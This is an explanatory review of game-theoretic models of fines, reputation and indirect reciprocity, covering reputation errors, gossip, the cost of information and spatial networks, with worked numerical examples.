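Ohtsuki and colleagues treat a fine as a form of reciprocity, which is direct if I fine you for cheating me and indirect if I fine you for cheating somebody else. On this view, a model that leaves out the later consequences of a fine leaves out the reason for imposing it.

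This fits their own model well. People in the model fine others only because q(b + β) is greater than α. If reputations were random, q would be zero and anyone who fined would lose α. Gardner and West reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans*, finding that natural selection favours punishment when individuals who punish also receive more cooperation.

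The argument is weaker for some models of public goods games. In Hauert and colleagues' model, punishers prosper because players can leave the game, even though nobody knows the punishers' reputation and groups change every round. In Henrich and Boyd's model, punishers survive because people copy the majority. Punishers in both models get nothing back for a particular fine. Ohtsuki and colleagues could still call these fines direct reciprocity, since they are a response to someone who harmed the punisher. But that describes only what provokes the fine, and comparing forms of punishment requires explaining why people who fine aren't replaced by people who don't.

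### Fines when resources are scarce

A computer simulation from 2015 found that fines can raise payoffs even when agents already base their help on reputation. Its fifty agents have fixed positions and about five neighbours each. Food arrives at random, so some agents become richer than others. Rich agents use up energy much faster than poor ones, so the population wastes less if the rich share. An agent can give up 6 units to give its poorest neighbour 5, and is more likely to do so if that neighbour has shared recently. Agents can also fine their richest neighbour, giving up 1 unit to take 5 from it.

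Each agent has its own thresholds for sharing and fining. Every 50 steps, the poorest agent adopts a slightly altered copy of the richest agent's thresholds. The table shows average energy per agent over the last third of the simulation.

| Rule | Scarce food | Moderate food | Plentiful food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing only | 138 | 204 | 270 |
| Anyone can fine anyone | 131 | 166 | 216 |
| Agents can fine only those with a worse reputation | 149 | 193 | 258 |
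| Everyone shares the cost and the proceeds of fines | 154 | 199 | 263 |

Restricted or shared fines helped when food was scarce but not when it was moderate or plentiful. Unrestricted fines did worst every time, and more than half of them went to agents who had done nothing wrong by the simulation's standard.

The simulation differs from the game that Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed. Its agents fine neighbours for being rich, and their reputation doesn't suffer if they fine nobody. Sharing is beneficial because energy is worth more to the poor, and a fine that takes energy from a rich agent also reduces inequality. The simulation therefore can't show that the 2009 formulas are wrong, but it suggests that fines may matter more under scarcity, which makes cooperation less rewarding. In the formulas, refusing help is likewise harder to sustain when b is smaller relative to c.

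Sharing the proceeds of fines matters in the 2009 model too. If the money went back to a large population, each fine would waste only α instead of α + β. In the worked case, fining would then give the best outcome for every q between 1/4 and 1/2, but refusing help would still be better by μα when q is above 1/2.

### Fines combined with paying help forward

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, claim that fines can increase the average payoff. They extend the strategy of the punishers above so that people who have just received help pass it on to the next person they meet, whatever that person's reputation. People who haven't just received help still help those of good reputation and fine the rest. Anyone who departs from this strategy gets a bad reputation, and nobody makes mistakes about reputations.

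This strategy can't keep defectors out of a population. If nearly everyone follows it, nearly everyone has just received help and passes it on, so a defector is almost always helped and almost never fined. As defectors multiply, more people go without help and start fining, and the two types settle into a stable mixture.

When b is 3 and c is 1, half the mixture without fines is defectors, and the average payoff is 0.75. With α at 0.5 and β at 1.5, the share of defectors falls to about 30% and the average payoff rises to about 1.13. Sasaki and Uchida call such fines productive because the extra cooperation adds more to the average payoff than the fines take away.

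But 0.75 is a low standard, because in the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a population that refuses help to people of bad reputation and makes no mistakes earns b − c, which is 2 here. Fines look productive because the strategy without them helps so many defectors. In the earlier worked case, where b and β are both 2, the strategy can't coexist with defectors without fines. With fines, it reaches about 63% of the population, but the average payoff is 0.33, compared with 1 for refusing help.

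Fines also make the strategy harder to establish. Without them, it can spread from a few people among defectors whenever b is more than twice c. With fines, in the example where b is 3, its followers must start as at least about 18% of the population, because a smaller group spends too much on fining.

The strongest argument for Sasaki and Uchida's mixture is that it can survive when keeping track of reputations lowers a player's payoff. If nobody passes help on, a population that fines has no defectors left to fine, so people who help everyone earn more by not keeping track, and they take over. Defectors can then invade. The mixture always contains defectors, and people who help everyone lose their good reputation by helping them.

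In much the same way, mistakes protect a population that fines. In the worked case with 5% errors, a donor who helps everyone meets a person of bad reputation once in 20 turns. If people disapprove of that help, the donor loses 0.5 more than by fining, plus 3.6 in expected reputation value. This total loss averages about 0.2 per turn as a donor, so keeping track of reputations is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2 per turn. Sasaki and Uchida's model leaves out mistakes and therefore this protection.

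### When the punishment has to go through a pot

When people can refuse help only by withholding contributions from a shared pot, as in Wei and colleagues' model, they also hurt players in good standing. This can change whether withholding help or fining wastes less.

In the earlier example, three players can each contribute 1 unit to a pot that doubles. If one of them has a bad reputation by mistake and the other two withhold their contributions, that player contributes alone and ends up 1.33 units worse off than if everyone had contributed. The other two each end up 0.33 units worse off, so the group loses 2 units in total.

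If all three contribute and the two players in good standing each fine the third 0.67 units, the player with the bad reputation loses the same 1.33 units. The other two lose only the 0.17 that each spends on fining, so the group loses about 1.67. The fines don't reduce the pot, whereas each contribution withheld destroys a net 1 unit. In this game, a fine therefore reduces the group's total payoff by less than withholding a contribution does whenever α + β is below 1.

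Withholding help remains easier to sustain than fining. A player who withholds help saves 0.33 units, while a player who fines pays 0.17 and needs a gain in reputation to make up for it. Players in Wei and colleagues' study can't fine one another, so the results don't show whether such a gain would be enough. The 2009 efficiency result therefore applies most safely to public goods games in which players can also refuse to help individual players.

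## Find out how the reputation information fails

In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, the only reputation error is that everyone gives a donor the same wrong reputation. Fines then rarely raise the average payoff. Kim and Murase compared this error with four others in the same helping game and found that fines work well against some of the others, even when the information is just as unreliable.

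The table applies their formulas to the earlier worked case, in which b is 2, c is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 2. In each row, one kind of failure happens 60% of the time and all other mistakes are very rare. A population that makes no mistakes earns 1, and a population of defectors earns 0.

| What goes wrong | What still goes right | Is refusing help stable? | Recipients fined if people fine | Average payoff if people fine |
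|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the donor's act, and the old reputation stays | People see 40% of acts | Yes | Almost none | 1.00 |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation | People know it in 40% of meetings | No | Almost none | 1.00 |
| A refusal passes for help | People recognise 40% of refusals | No | Almost none | 1.00 |
| Everyone gives the donor a random reputation | People judge 40% of acts correctly and toss a coin for the rest | No | 30% | −0.05 |
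| The donor tries to help and fails | 40% of attempts succeed | No | 37.5% | −0.69 |

Fining is stable in every row, but in the last two it leaves people worse off than if everybody defected.

### When nobody sees the act

Suppose that people see only 40% of what donors do, and that a donor keeps the same reputation when nobody is watching. Refusing to help then loses a donor as much on average as when people see every act. When people see every act, a donor who refuses can regain a good reputation at the next turn as a donor, and so misses out on b once. When they see 40% of acts, a refusal has a 60% chance of going unnoticed, but a donor who is seen refusing needs 2.5 turns on average before anyone sees them do something better, and so misses out on 2.5b. The average loss from refusing is therefore 40% of 2.5b, which is b.

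The same happens with fines, where a player with a bad reputation loses b + β each time. So unseen acts don't make either punishment harder to sustain. Kim and Murase prove that the cancellation also holds for norms that depend on the donor's own past reputation.

The argument assumes that players stay in the community for a long time. Suppose people see only 5% of acts, and a player expects to need help ten more times before leaving. A good reputation gained now may last for all ten, but the player has only a 5% chance of gaining it. Helping costs 1 and brings an expected 0.80, so refusing is better. If people fine players with bad reputations, helping brings an expected 1.61. Fines can therefore be useful where people stay only briefly and see few of one another's acts.

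### When nobody knows the recipient

People may also forget an old reputation before they get new information. Kim and Murase model this as reputation fading. With probability q_f, the donor and everyone watching know the recipient's reputation. Otherwise, the recipient is a stranger to all of them.

For everybody to cooperate, people have to help strangers and think badly of anyone who doesn't. A defector then loses b only when people know that the defector has a bad reputation, so refusing help to defectors is stable if

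q_f·b > c.

If people fine defectors, being recognised costs a defector b + β, and the condition is

q_f(b + β) > max(c, α).

In the worked case, refusing is stable if people know more than half of reputations, and fining is stable if they know more than a quarter. Those are the same thresholds as for q in the previous section, where people gave donors the wrong reputation. But when reputations fade, people almost never have to pay for a fine, because nearly everyone has either a good reputation or none. A population that fines earns 0.99 when it knows 40% of reputations, even if it also gets 1% of reputations wrong.

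The advantage disappears if people are suspicious of strangers. In the same case, the population would earn 0.40 if people approved of refusing strangers and −1.10 if they approved of fining them. Kim and Murase compare the better rule to the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty".

Their model also assumes that donors and observers are always equally well informed. If only the donor knew that a recipient was a defector, observers would see a justified fine as an attack on a stranger.

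A community that sees 40% of acts can therefore sustain cooperation without fines if it keeps each reputation until it gets new information, but it needs fines if it treats everyone it hasn't seen lately as a stranger.

### When a refusal passes for help

Defectors have good reason to disguise what they do. Murase adds this possibility to the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues. In Murase's version, people recognise a refusal to help with probability ξ, the detectability of defection, and otherwise mistake it for help. They always recognise help and fines correctly.

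Someone who refuses to help a person of good reputation now gets away with it a share 1 − ξ of the time. Refusing help to defectors is therefore stable only if

qξb > c,

where q is again 1 − 2μ. Fining is stable if

qξ(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

The second condition doesn't contain ξ because it concerns people who fail to fine someone of bad reputation. Under the most robust norm, refusing to help such a person and helping them both earn a bad reputation, so a player who avoids the cost of fining by doing nothing gets one even if people mistake the inaction for help.

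In the worked case, q is close to 1 and ξ is 0.4. If people punish by refusing help, a defector saves 1 and expects to lose 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so defecting is profitable. If they punish with fines, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so defecting is unprofitable. Hardly anyone then defects, so hardly anyone gets fined, and the population earns nearly 1.

The comparison changes if the same amount of error comes from wrong reputations. Suppose q is 0.9 and ξ is 0.5 in one community, and q is 0.5 and ξ is 0.9 in another. The product qξ is 0.45 in both, so refusing fails in both and fining deters defectors equally well. But the average payoff is 0.83 in the community that overlooks refusals and 0.13 in the one that gets reputations wrong.

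Murase suggests that a society could choose which of these errors to make by giving people the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the evidence about what a donor did is clear 40% of the time. If people toss a coin in the other cases, 30% of the population ends up with a bad reputation by mistake, and fining earns −0.05. If they assume the best instead, fining earns 1. A defector expects to lose 1.6 under either custom, so the lenient one deters defection just as well.

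Heavier fines can make up for even poorer detection. If people recognise only one refusal in ten, β has to exceed 8. A fine that large reduces earnings only slightly if nobody gets it by mistake, and with a β of 9, the population would still earn about 0.90 even if 1% of donors had wrong reputations.

All this depends on helpers being able to show that they helped. Murase assumes that they try to make their behaviour clear to avoid punishment. If people often mistook help for refusal, they would fine helpers, and the results would be much closer to those for wrong reputations.

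### When fines fall on people who meant well

As the previous section showed, wrong reputations make fines expensive even when everybody follows the rules, because people impose a fine whenever they meet someone in bad standing.

Failed attempts to help do even more damage. When 40% of attempts succeed, 60% of donors who meet someone in good standing fail to help and lose their own good standing. Donors who meet someone in bad standing impose a fine, which cannot fail, so they keep or regain good standing. Losses and gains of good standing balance when 37.5% of the population is in bad standing.

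If s is the share of attempts that succeed, refusing is stable when sb > c, and fining is stable when sb + β > max(c, α). In the worked case, fining is stable however often attempts fail, because β alone is larger than both c and α. But people earn more under fining than under universal defection only if more than 71% of attempts succeed, and refusing is stable once more than half succeed. These fines therefore don't make people better off at any failure rate.

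Milder fines could do only slightly better. The formulas imply that fining can be the best stable outcome only if α + β is less than c, so a fine would have to take less from the two people together than one act of help takes from the helper. For wrong reputations, the limit was b + c, which is much higher.

These results seem harsh partly because people following the norm judge donors by outcomes rather than intentions. A community that could tell accidents from refusals would have no reason to fine people for accidents, but some defectors would then claim their refusals were accidents.

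### When several things go wrong at once

Glynatsi and colleagues derived conditions that cover wrong reputations, failed attempts and unrecognised refusals together. Under their general rule, a donor should choose the act a norm prescribes over an alternative if the extra chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the value of a good reputation, exceeds the extra cost. The norm is evolutionarily stable if this holds for every alternative and every combination of the donor's and recipient's reputations.

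For the simplest norms that sustain cooperation, in which the donor's own past reputation plays no part, refusing is stable if

qsξb > c.

Small problems therefore add up. If people get 10% of reputations wrong, fail in 10% of their attempts to help and overlook 10% of refusals, b has to be at least 1.54 times c. With any one of these problems alone, 1.25 times c would be enough.

Applying the same method to fines gives

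qξ(sb + β) > c and q(sb + β) > α.

Failed attempts to help reduce the value of being helped but don't weaken the fine, so fining defectors can hold them off under worse conditions than refusing to help them can. As the table showed, we can't tell from this whether the population is better off.

Making a bad reputation harder to lose can also make a norm more robust. Glynatsi and colleagues found that the most error-tolerant of the eight best-known cooperative norms keeps a donor in bad standing, whatever the donor does, when the recipient is also in bad standing. People then have more to lose from a bad reputation, but more of them are in bad standing at any time, which would make fines more expensive if people used them.

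### When people disagree about who is good

All the calculations so far assume that people share the same opinion of a donor, even when it is wrong. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, proved that when people form private opinions instead, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if those opinions are statistically independent, meaning that one person's opinion of somebody doesn't help predict anyone else's.

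The paper explains the result with three people. Alice can help Bob, and Charlie is watching. Alice wants Charlie to think well of her, so Charlie's opinion of Bob is the one that matters. She knows only her own opinion of Bob and can't infer Charlie's from it, so her expected gain from helping Bob is the same whether she thinks well or badly of him. If the gain exceeds c, she should help everybody, and if it doesn't, she should help nobody. Either way, she does better by ignoring reputations.

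Under the norm called stern judging, a donor earns a good reputation only by helping people in good standing or refusing people in bad standing. The norm works very well when everybody agrees on who is in good standing. When people form their opinions independently, half of those opinions end up good and half bad, as if by coin toss. Helping and refusing then each win approval half the time, so nobody has any reason to help.

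Disagreements can also spread. Suppose everybody sees Carol help Bob, but Alice mistakenly thinks badly of Bob. Alice now thinks badly of Carol for helping him, while the others approve of Carol. When Alice later refuses to help Carol, the others think badly of Alice. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, describe earlier work in which populations split into camps that disapprove of each other, even though everyone follows the same norm.

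Reputations can therefore fail even when everyone sees the same events. Murase and Hilbe calculated that if everybody watches every act but each person misjudges 2% of them, opinions under stern judging end up no better than chance, and cooperation isn't stable however large b is.

Simple standing, a more lenient norm, does better. It approves of helping anyone and of refusing to help people in bad standing. If Charlie thinks well of someone under this norm, the chance that Alice does too is about 98%. But cooperation is stable only if b is less than about twice c, even though larger benefits usually make cooperation easier. When Alice thinks badly of Bob, there is still about a 50% chance that Charlie thinks well of him, because many bad opinions are one person's mistake. If b is more than about twice c, Alice does better by helping Bob in case Charlie thinks well of him.

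Unseen acts also stop being harmless when opinions are private, because their effects no longer cancel out. Kim and Murase point out that when people see fewer acts, they have less experience in common and their opinions drift apart. A community that relies on its members' own observations can't assume that seeing a few acts is as good as seeing them all.

Murase and Hilbe's proof covers only populations in which everybody follows the same norm, so cooperation may still be possible in mixed populations. Earlier models suggest that people who follow simple standing can coexist with people who help everybody, but it is unknown whether such mixtures could resist every other strategy.

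### How much gossip it takes

Talking about other people can bring opinions closer together. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much talk is enough. In their model, people first observe one another separately. Then, in each round of gossip, everyone consults a randomly chosen person about each member of the community and adopts that person's view of the member. After the gossip, people observe one another again and the cycle repeats.

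Under stern judging without gossip, the population always ended up defecting. With enough gossip, people who helped only those they thought well of could resist both defectors and people who helped everyone. Murase and Hilbe found the same threshold for gossip with a different method, and showed that this much gossip also protects against any other way of choosing whom to help.

The table applies the formula for that threshold to a community of 100 people who misjudge 2% of acts. The last column is for the case where people can instead consult a single shared source.

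| Benefit compared with cost | Rounds of gossip between observations | Share of opinions taken from a single source |
|---|---|---|
| b = 5c | 12 | 33% |
| b = 2c | 32 | 52% |

Kawakatsu and colleagues proved that the two kinds of gossip have the same effect when the amounts are matched in this way. But the rounds of gossip needed grow with the size of the community. With 1,000 people they would increase tenfold, while the share of opinions taken from a single source would stay the same. A shared source, such as a public record of who has helped, therefore seems a more practical way to bring a large community to agreement.

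The source of gossip in the model is a randomly chosen member of the community, who has no better information than anyone else. Gossip supports cooperation because people copy the same opinion, so their opinions agree even if they aren't more accurate. False gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether it makes people look better or worse and by how much.

Cooperation becomes stable at the threshold, but it can still be well short of full cooperation there. When b is twice c, only about 67% of opinions are good at the threshold, so people refuse one another about a third of the time. If they take 80% of their opinions from the shared source, the share of good opinions rises to 94%.

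Private disagreement about reputations matters for fines, which Murase and Hilbe leave out of their model. If people in the worked case, where a third of opinions are bad, fined everyone they thought badly of, the average payoff would be about −0.15. Private disagreement therefore seems to be another failure that makes fines wasteful. But Murase suspects that fines might be especially useful here. When people punish by refusing help, someone who doesn't know the recipient's history can't tell a punisher from a free rider, whereas nobody would mistake a fine for free riding. It is not yet known which effect is stronger.

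### Keeping a finer score

People can also stop disagreements from spreading by being slower to change their minds. Schmid and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a score, for example from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each act that counts as good under the norm, subtracts one for each act that counts as bad, and treats anyone with a score of at least 0 as good.

If Alice misreads one of Bob's acts, her score for him may drop from 5 to 4, and she still thinks well of him. With only two labels, the same mistake would make her label him bad, and she would misjudge everyone who helped him. In simulations where people misread 10% of acts, four of the eight best-known norms reached cooperation rates well above 75%. Populations also recovered from a single disagreement more often and more quickly than with two labels.

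According to Lab Manager, researchers in Joshua Plotkin's laboratory found a similar benefit in looking at several of a person's acts and forgiving some bad ones, which they call "look twice, forgive once". Both methods give people the benefit of the doubt, much like Murase's custom for unclear evidence, but they also let a defector with a good record get away with a few refusals.

### Who pays for the information

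All this watching, remembering and talking takes time, which the models above leave out. Suzuki and Kimura include it in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*. In their model, an observer sees each act and decides whether to give up some payoff to establish and spread the donor's reputation. Reporting doesn't change how anyone treats the observer, so someone who helps the same people but never reports always earns more, however small the loss from reporting. Eventually nobody reports, and without reputations people stop helping.

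In simulations with 200 people, a reporting cost of 1% of b was enough to destroy cooperation under all three norms tested. Adding a second observer, who could report on whether the first had done the job, rescued cooperation only if the additional reports were free. Otherwise, people saved money by not reporting on the observers, just as second-order free riders save money by not fining defectors.

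People still save money by refusing to help a defector, and those who ignore reputations still lose by helping the wrong people. But neither fact deters anyone from using reputations that others have paid to establish.

The remedy that Sasaki and colleagues propose, mentioned earlier, is to refuse help to anyone who hasn't paid for the reputation system in advance. A player who pays loses a fee, k, but keeps receiving help. If attempts to help fail with probability e, paying is stable when

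(b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e) > k.

With b at 1.5, c at 1 and 1% of attempts failing, the fee can be as high as 0.49. Sasaki and colleagues set it at 0.3, a large fee equal to 60% of the two people's combined net gain from one act of help. At that fee, about 61.5% of all possible starting mixes of strategies led to a population in which everyone paid.

Sasaki and colleagues have in mind something like automatic payment of a utility bill, which creates a record of who has paid. In a small community without such a record, somebody would have to keep track of who had contributed, and the problem would return.

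The remaining gap is that a player could pay the fee but keep helping non-payers whose records are otherwise good. While everyone pays, such players earn the same as the rest, so they could become common by chance and make it safe to stop paying. Preliminary results suggest that occasional mistakes about payment would put these players at a disadvantage.

People who supply information might also benefit from doing so. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* argues that spreading news of people's reputations makes others cooperate with the gossip, so gossips become more common and keep the reputation system going. Suzuki and Kimura's result, by contrast, depends on the assumption that nobody treats an observer differently for reporting.

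Suzuki and Kimura themselves suggest that people who report on others could survive if they mostly dealt with one another. Neighbours who all report would share the benefits of good information, while people who don't report would have neighbours who know nothing about anyone.

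## Put the players on a network

In most of the models so far, people meet at random, so punishers and second-order free riders deal with the same mix of players. On a network, players deal only with a few fixed neighbours and copy only them. Punishers can then deal mostly with other punishers and keep more of the benefit of their fines, much as Suzuki and Kimura expected of people who report on others.

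### What happens at the edge of a cluster

Suppose players sit on a square grid and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with the eight players around them. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.2, and the cooperator loses 0.2. If half the population cooperates and players meet at random, a cooperator earns 3.2 on average from eight games and a defector earns 4.8.

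Suppose the cooperators occupy one half of the grid and the defectors the other, with a straight border between them. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 4.4. The defector opposite has only three cooperators to exploit and earns 3.6. Cooperators can therefore persist by interacting mostly with one another, an effect called network reciprocity.

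But borders are rarely straight. A defector who juts into cooperative territory and touches five cooperators earns 6.0. A lone defector among cooperators earns 9.6, while each of its neighbours earns 6.8. The outcome depends on what happens at the edges of clusters and in the holes that defectors open inside them. Fines matter only there, because a punisher with no defectors nearby has nobody to fine and pays nothing.

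Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, showed how putting players on a network can get rid of second-order free riders. In their public goods game, players sit on a grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the player's four neighbours. In randomly formed groups of five, defectors take over whenever the multiplier is below 5, even if some cooperators punish. On the grid, some cooperators survive without any fines once the multiplier exceeds 3.74.

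The simulations began with all the strategies scattered at random. Defectors spread quickly and left only small islands of cooperators. Inside an island, punishers and non-punishers earned the same, so random copying soon left most islands with a single type. Islands of punishers then pushed the defectors back. Islands of non-punishers no longer had punishers beside them for protection, so they shrank and disappeared without anyone having to fine these second-order free riders. With a multiplier of 3.8 and a punisher among four defectors paying 0.1, defectors disappeared too once a player who defected among four punishers lost about 0.33.

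Helbing and colleagues also tested punishers who defected themselves. These players fined other defectors and exploited the cooperators they protected. This worked at moderate fines, but defecting punishers also fine one another, so above a certain fine they died out and the population behaved as if there were no punishment.

### Fines from two steps away

Wen and colleagues used the grid to compare direct and indirect punishment. Their game is the prisoner's dilemma described above, followed by a stage in which players can pay α to take β from a defector. Players can punish defectors among their eight neighbours under direct punishment, and among the 16 players in the next ring, their neighbours' neighbours, under indirect punishment. They summarise indirect punishment as "I help you by punishing those who defect against you".

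Players either cooperate or defect, and either punish defectors or don't, which gives four strategies. In each update, a randomly chosen player compares total earnings with a random neighbour and usually copies the strategy of whoever earned more. The grids held between 10,000 and 160,000 players.

Wen and colleagues ran a mild and a strong version of the game. In the mild version, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.05, the cooperator loses 0.05, and 56% of players cooperate without punishment. The strong version uses the payoffs above, and cooperation dies out without punishment. The results fell into the same four regions in both versions.

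| Cost and fine | Result |
|---|---|
| Both low, with the fine slightly above the cost | Indirect fines produce more cooperation |
| Both higher | Direct fines produce more cooperation |
| Low cost, high fine | Everyone cooperates under either |
| Cost usually above the fine | Neither does much better than no punishment |

In the strong version with β at 0.2, indirect fines led everyone to cooperate when α was below 0.02 and worked better than direct fines when α was below 0.04. Their effect then fell quickly as α rose, and cooperation disappeared above an α of 0.1, compared with 0.15 under direct fines.

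The payoffs show why indirect fines do better when they cost little to impose. With β at 0.2 and α at 0.01, a single defector in a population of cooperators who punish earns 9.6 from the eight games before fines. Under direct punishment, eight neighbours each take 0.2, which leaves the defector 8.0. Those neighbours earn about 6.8, so they copy the defector. Under indirect punishment, 16 players each take 0.2, which leaves the defector 6.4. The neighbours still earn about 6.8, so defection doesn't spread.

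Direct fines do, however, keep defectors from taking over the whole network. Once the lone defector's eight neighbours have also defected, a defector at the corner of this three-by-three block touches only five cooperators and earns 5.0 after fines. Three of those five cooperators earn more, either 5.6 or 6.8. Without fines, the corner defector would earn 6.0, more than all but one of them. This fits the simulations, in which punishing cooperators and defectors coexisted under direct fines at these values.

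### When 16 targets are too many

In the reverse case, a three-by-three block of punishing cooperators sits among defectors. Having more possible targets now hurts the punishers, because they pay to punish every defector within reach. The table compares the two kinds of fine at β = 0.2.

| | Direct fines | Indirect fines |
|---|---|---|
| Fines that the nine punishers impose per round | 32 | 112 |
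| Fines that hit defectors touching the block | 32 | 56 |
| Earnings of a punisher in the middle of a side, α = 0.01 | 4.37 | 4.27 |
| Earnings of the same punisher, α = 0.11 | 4.07 | 2.97 |
| Earnings of the defector directly opposite | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Half of the indirect fines fall on defectors who don't touch the block and so weren't profiting from it. The defector directly opposite the punisher loses the same amount under direct and indirect punishment. The extra fines hardly matter when fines are cheap, but when α is 0.11 they cost the punisher more than 1 unit, and the defector opposite ends up with a slightly higher payoff than the punisher. Even the player in the centre of the block, who has no defecting neighbours, pays for 16 fines.

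Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. At an α of 0.11, blocks of punishers shrank under direct fines but survived. Under indirect fines they collapsed, because the punishers spent much more while the total fines on defectors rose only a little.

Heavier fines can also undermine cooperation when punishment is indirect. With α at 0.03, direct fines eliminated defectors once β reached 0.26. Indirect fines produced some cooperation at a β of only 0.1, but as β rose further, second-order free riders replaced the punishers and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation returned only when β exceeded 0.58, and defectors didn't disappear until β reached 0.66.

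The probable reason is that players copy their neighbours and so compete with them. A direct fine lowers a competitor's earnings. An indirect fine protects the neighbour standing between the punisher and the defector. That neighbour is also a competitor, and may be a cooperator who never pays for a fine.

The figure of 0.26 overstates how secure cooperation is under direct fines. With that fine, a lone defector among punishing cooperators would still earn about 7.5, more than the neighbours' 6.8. But players in the model only copy strategies that a neighbour already uses, so defectors can't return once they have died out. Keeping out a new defector would take a direct fine of about 0.35 but an indirect fine of only about 0.18, if everybody still punished.

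### What a fair test would hold constant

A surrounded defector faces up to 16 fines under indirect punishment and up to eight under direct punishment. This difference explains the whole advantage of indirect fines in the lone-defector example. If the 16 players each took 0.1 instead of 0.2, the defector would keep 8.0, as under direct punishment. Raising the fine from each of the eight neighbours to 0.4 would leave the defector with 6.4, as under indirect punishment.

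A fair test would keep the total that a surrounded defector can lose, and the total that a surrounded punisher can spend, the same for direct and indirect punishment. This could be done by halving α and β for indirect fines, or by letting each player fine only eight of the 16 players in the outer ring. Helbing and colleagues scale fines and costs by the number of other players in a group, but only for direct punishment.

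Halving the amounts would probably leave indirect fines at a disadvantage. In the example with nine punishers and an α of 0.11 for direct fines, the punisher in the middle of a side would earn about 3.7 under halved indirect fines, compared with 4.1 under direct ones, and the defector opposite would earn 3.3 instead of 3.0. New simulations would have to confirm this for whole populations, where clusters have many shapes.

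Unlike in most work on indirect punishment, players in this study's model have no reputations, and they punish with fines rather than by refusing to help. They always know what players two steps away have just done, so the information failures described in the previous section cannot occur. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have redefined indirect punishment, and suggest that modelling withheld help would need networks that can represent interactions among three or more people.

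Another difficulty is that the game is pairwise. On the grid Helbing and colleagues use for the public goods game, players two steps apart can belong to the same group. A defector two steps away may therefore be taking a share of a pot to which the punisher contributed, which makes the punisher a victim. A bystander would have to be at least three steps away and would need some way to find out what happened there.

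Where indirect fines lead everyone to cooperate, efficiency also peaks, since nobody pays for fines and every player earns 8. But the model leaves out antisocial punishment, and the two kinds of punisher never compete in the same population. It shows only that 16 cheap fines can hold back defectors better than eight.

### Spending more on fines at the border

If punishment matters mainly at the edges of clusters, punishers could concentrate their efforts there. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, tested this in groups of five on a grid. Ordinary punishers always give up α to reduce a defector's payoff by β. Other punishers double both amounts in groups where at least half the members (three of five) contribute. Such groups are common where cooperators meet defectors and rare deep inside defectors'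 territory.

With a multiplier of 2.5 and α at 0.4, defectors no longer dominated the population once β reached about 0.46. In a second design, punishers doubled their fines in groups where fewer than half contributed, and the threshold rose to about 0.54. A punisher alone with four defectors pays 1.6 for ordinary fines and 3.2 for doubled ones, and is unlikely to win over a neighbour either way. In a group with a single defector, doubling would cost only 0.4 more. A defector saves 0.5 per group by not contributing, which is more than one ordinary fine of 0.46 but less than a doubled one.

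The 15% difference, between thresholds of 0.46 and 0.54, compares two designs that double fines in different places, though the abstract presents it as a saving over uniform fines. Both populations also contain ordinary punishers. The thresholds refer to the basic fine, and where fines are doubled, a defector who meets a flexible punisher pays twice as much, as does the punisher. Lee and colleagues therefore show that it is better to double fines where cooperation is common than where it is rare, but the thresholds alone don't measure how much punishers spend in total.

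The advantage also depends on the starting arrangement and the parameter values. When the simulation started from blocks of a single strategy instead of a random mix, the higher threshold fell from 0.54 to 0.51. With a multiplier of 4, the grid alone kept about half the population cooperating, and in runs with α at 0.9 and β at 0.5, the two designs ended with almost the same share of cooperators.

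These punishers belong to the defector's group, so their fines are direct punishment. To do the same, a bystander would need to know where the border was.

### A reputation for punishing, on a grid

In *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003) studied groups of three players on a grid. Fines alone made cooperation much more common. They also gave players a reputation for being willing or unwilling to punish, which let others exploit the unwilling. Hauert (2007) explains in *Reward & Punishment* that adding reputation led to highly cooperative and fair outcomes by making individuals readier to exploit others when they could get away with it.

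For example, three players can each put €1 into a pot that is doubled and split equally, and each contributes only if they see a punisher among the other two. Three punishers all contribute and gain €1 each, while three non-punishers contribute nothing and gain nothing. Clusters of punishers therefore earn more and spread. If everybody always contributed, both clusters would earn €1 per player and punishers would have no advantage.

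In the simulations by dos Santos and Wedekind, groups formed anew for every game, so strangers shared the benefit of a punisher's reputation. On a grid, the benefit goes to a few neighbours who are often punishers too. Reputation supports direct punishment on a grid because the punishers belong to the group that the defector has cheated.

In *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use reputation to decide which groups to punish. A player's reputation ranges from 0 to 20, rising by a point after each contribution and falling by a point after each failure to contribute. An outside institution fines defectors in groups whose average reputation is below a threshold and tolerates defection in groups above it.

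With a multiplier of 2.5 and a fine of 0.2, cooperation increased as the threshold rose and tolerance fell. Everyone defected at a threshold of 0, since no group could fall below it. Cooperators formed stable clusters at thresholds of 4 and 12, and at 16 they replaced all the defectors. At a threshold of 1, a fine of 0.25 lowered the multiplier needed for cooperation from 2.8 to 2.1, and a fine of 0.5 lowered it to about 1.1.

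That is what we would expect when only defectors lose anything from punishment. The institution pays no α, so there are no second-order free riders, and it never gets a reputation wrong. Tolerance has no benefit under these assumptions. It might help if people sometimes recorded contributions as defections, since giving people the benefit of the doubt made fines much less wasteful in Murase's model.

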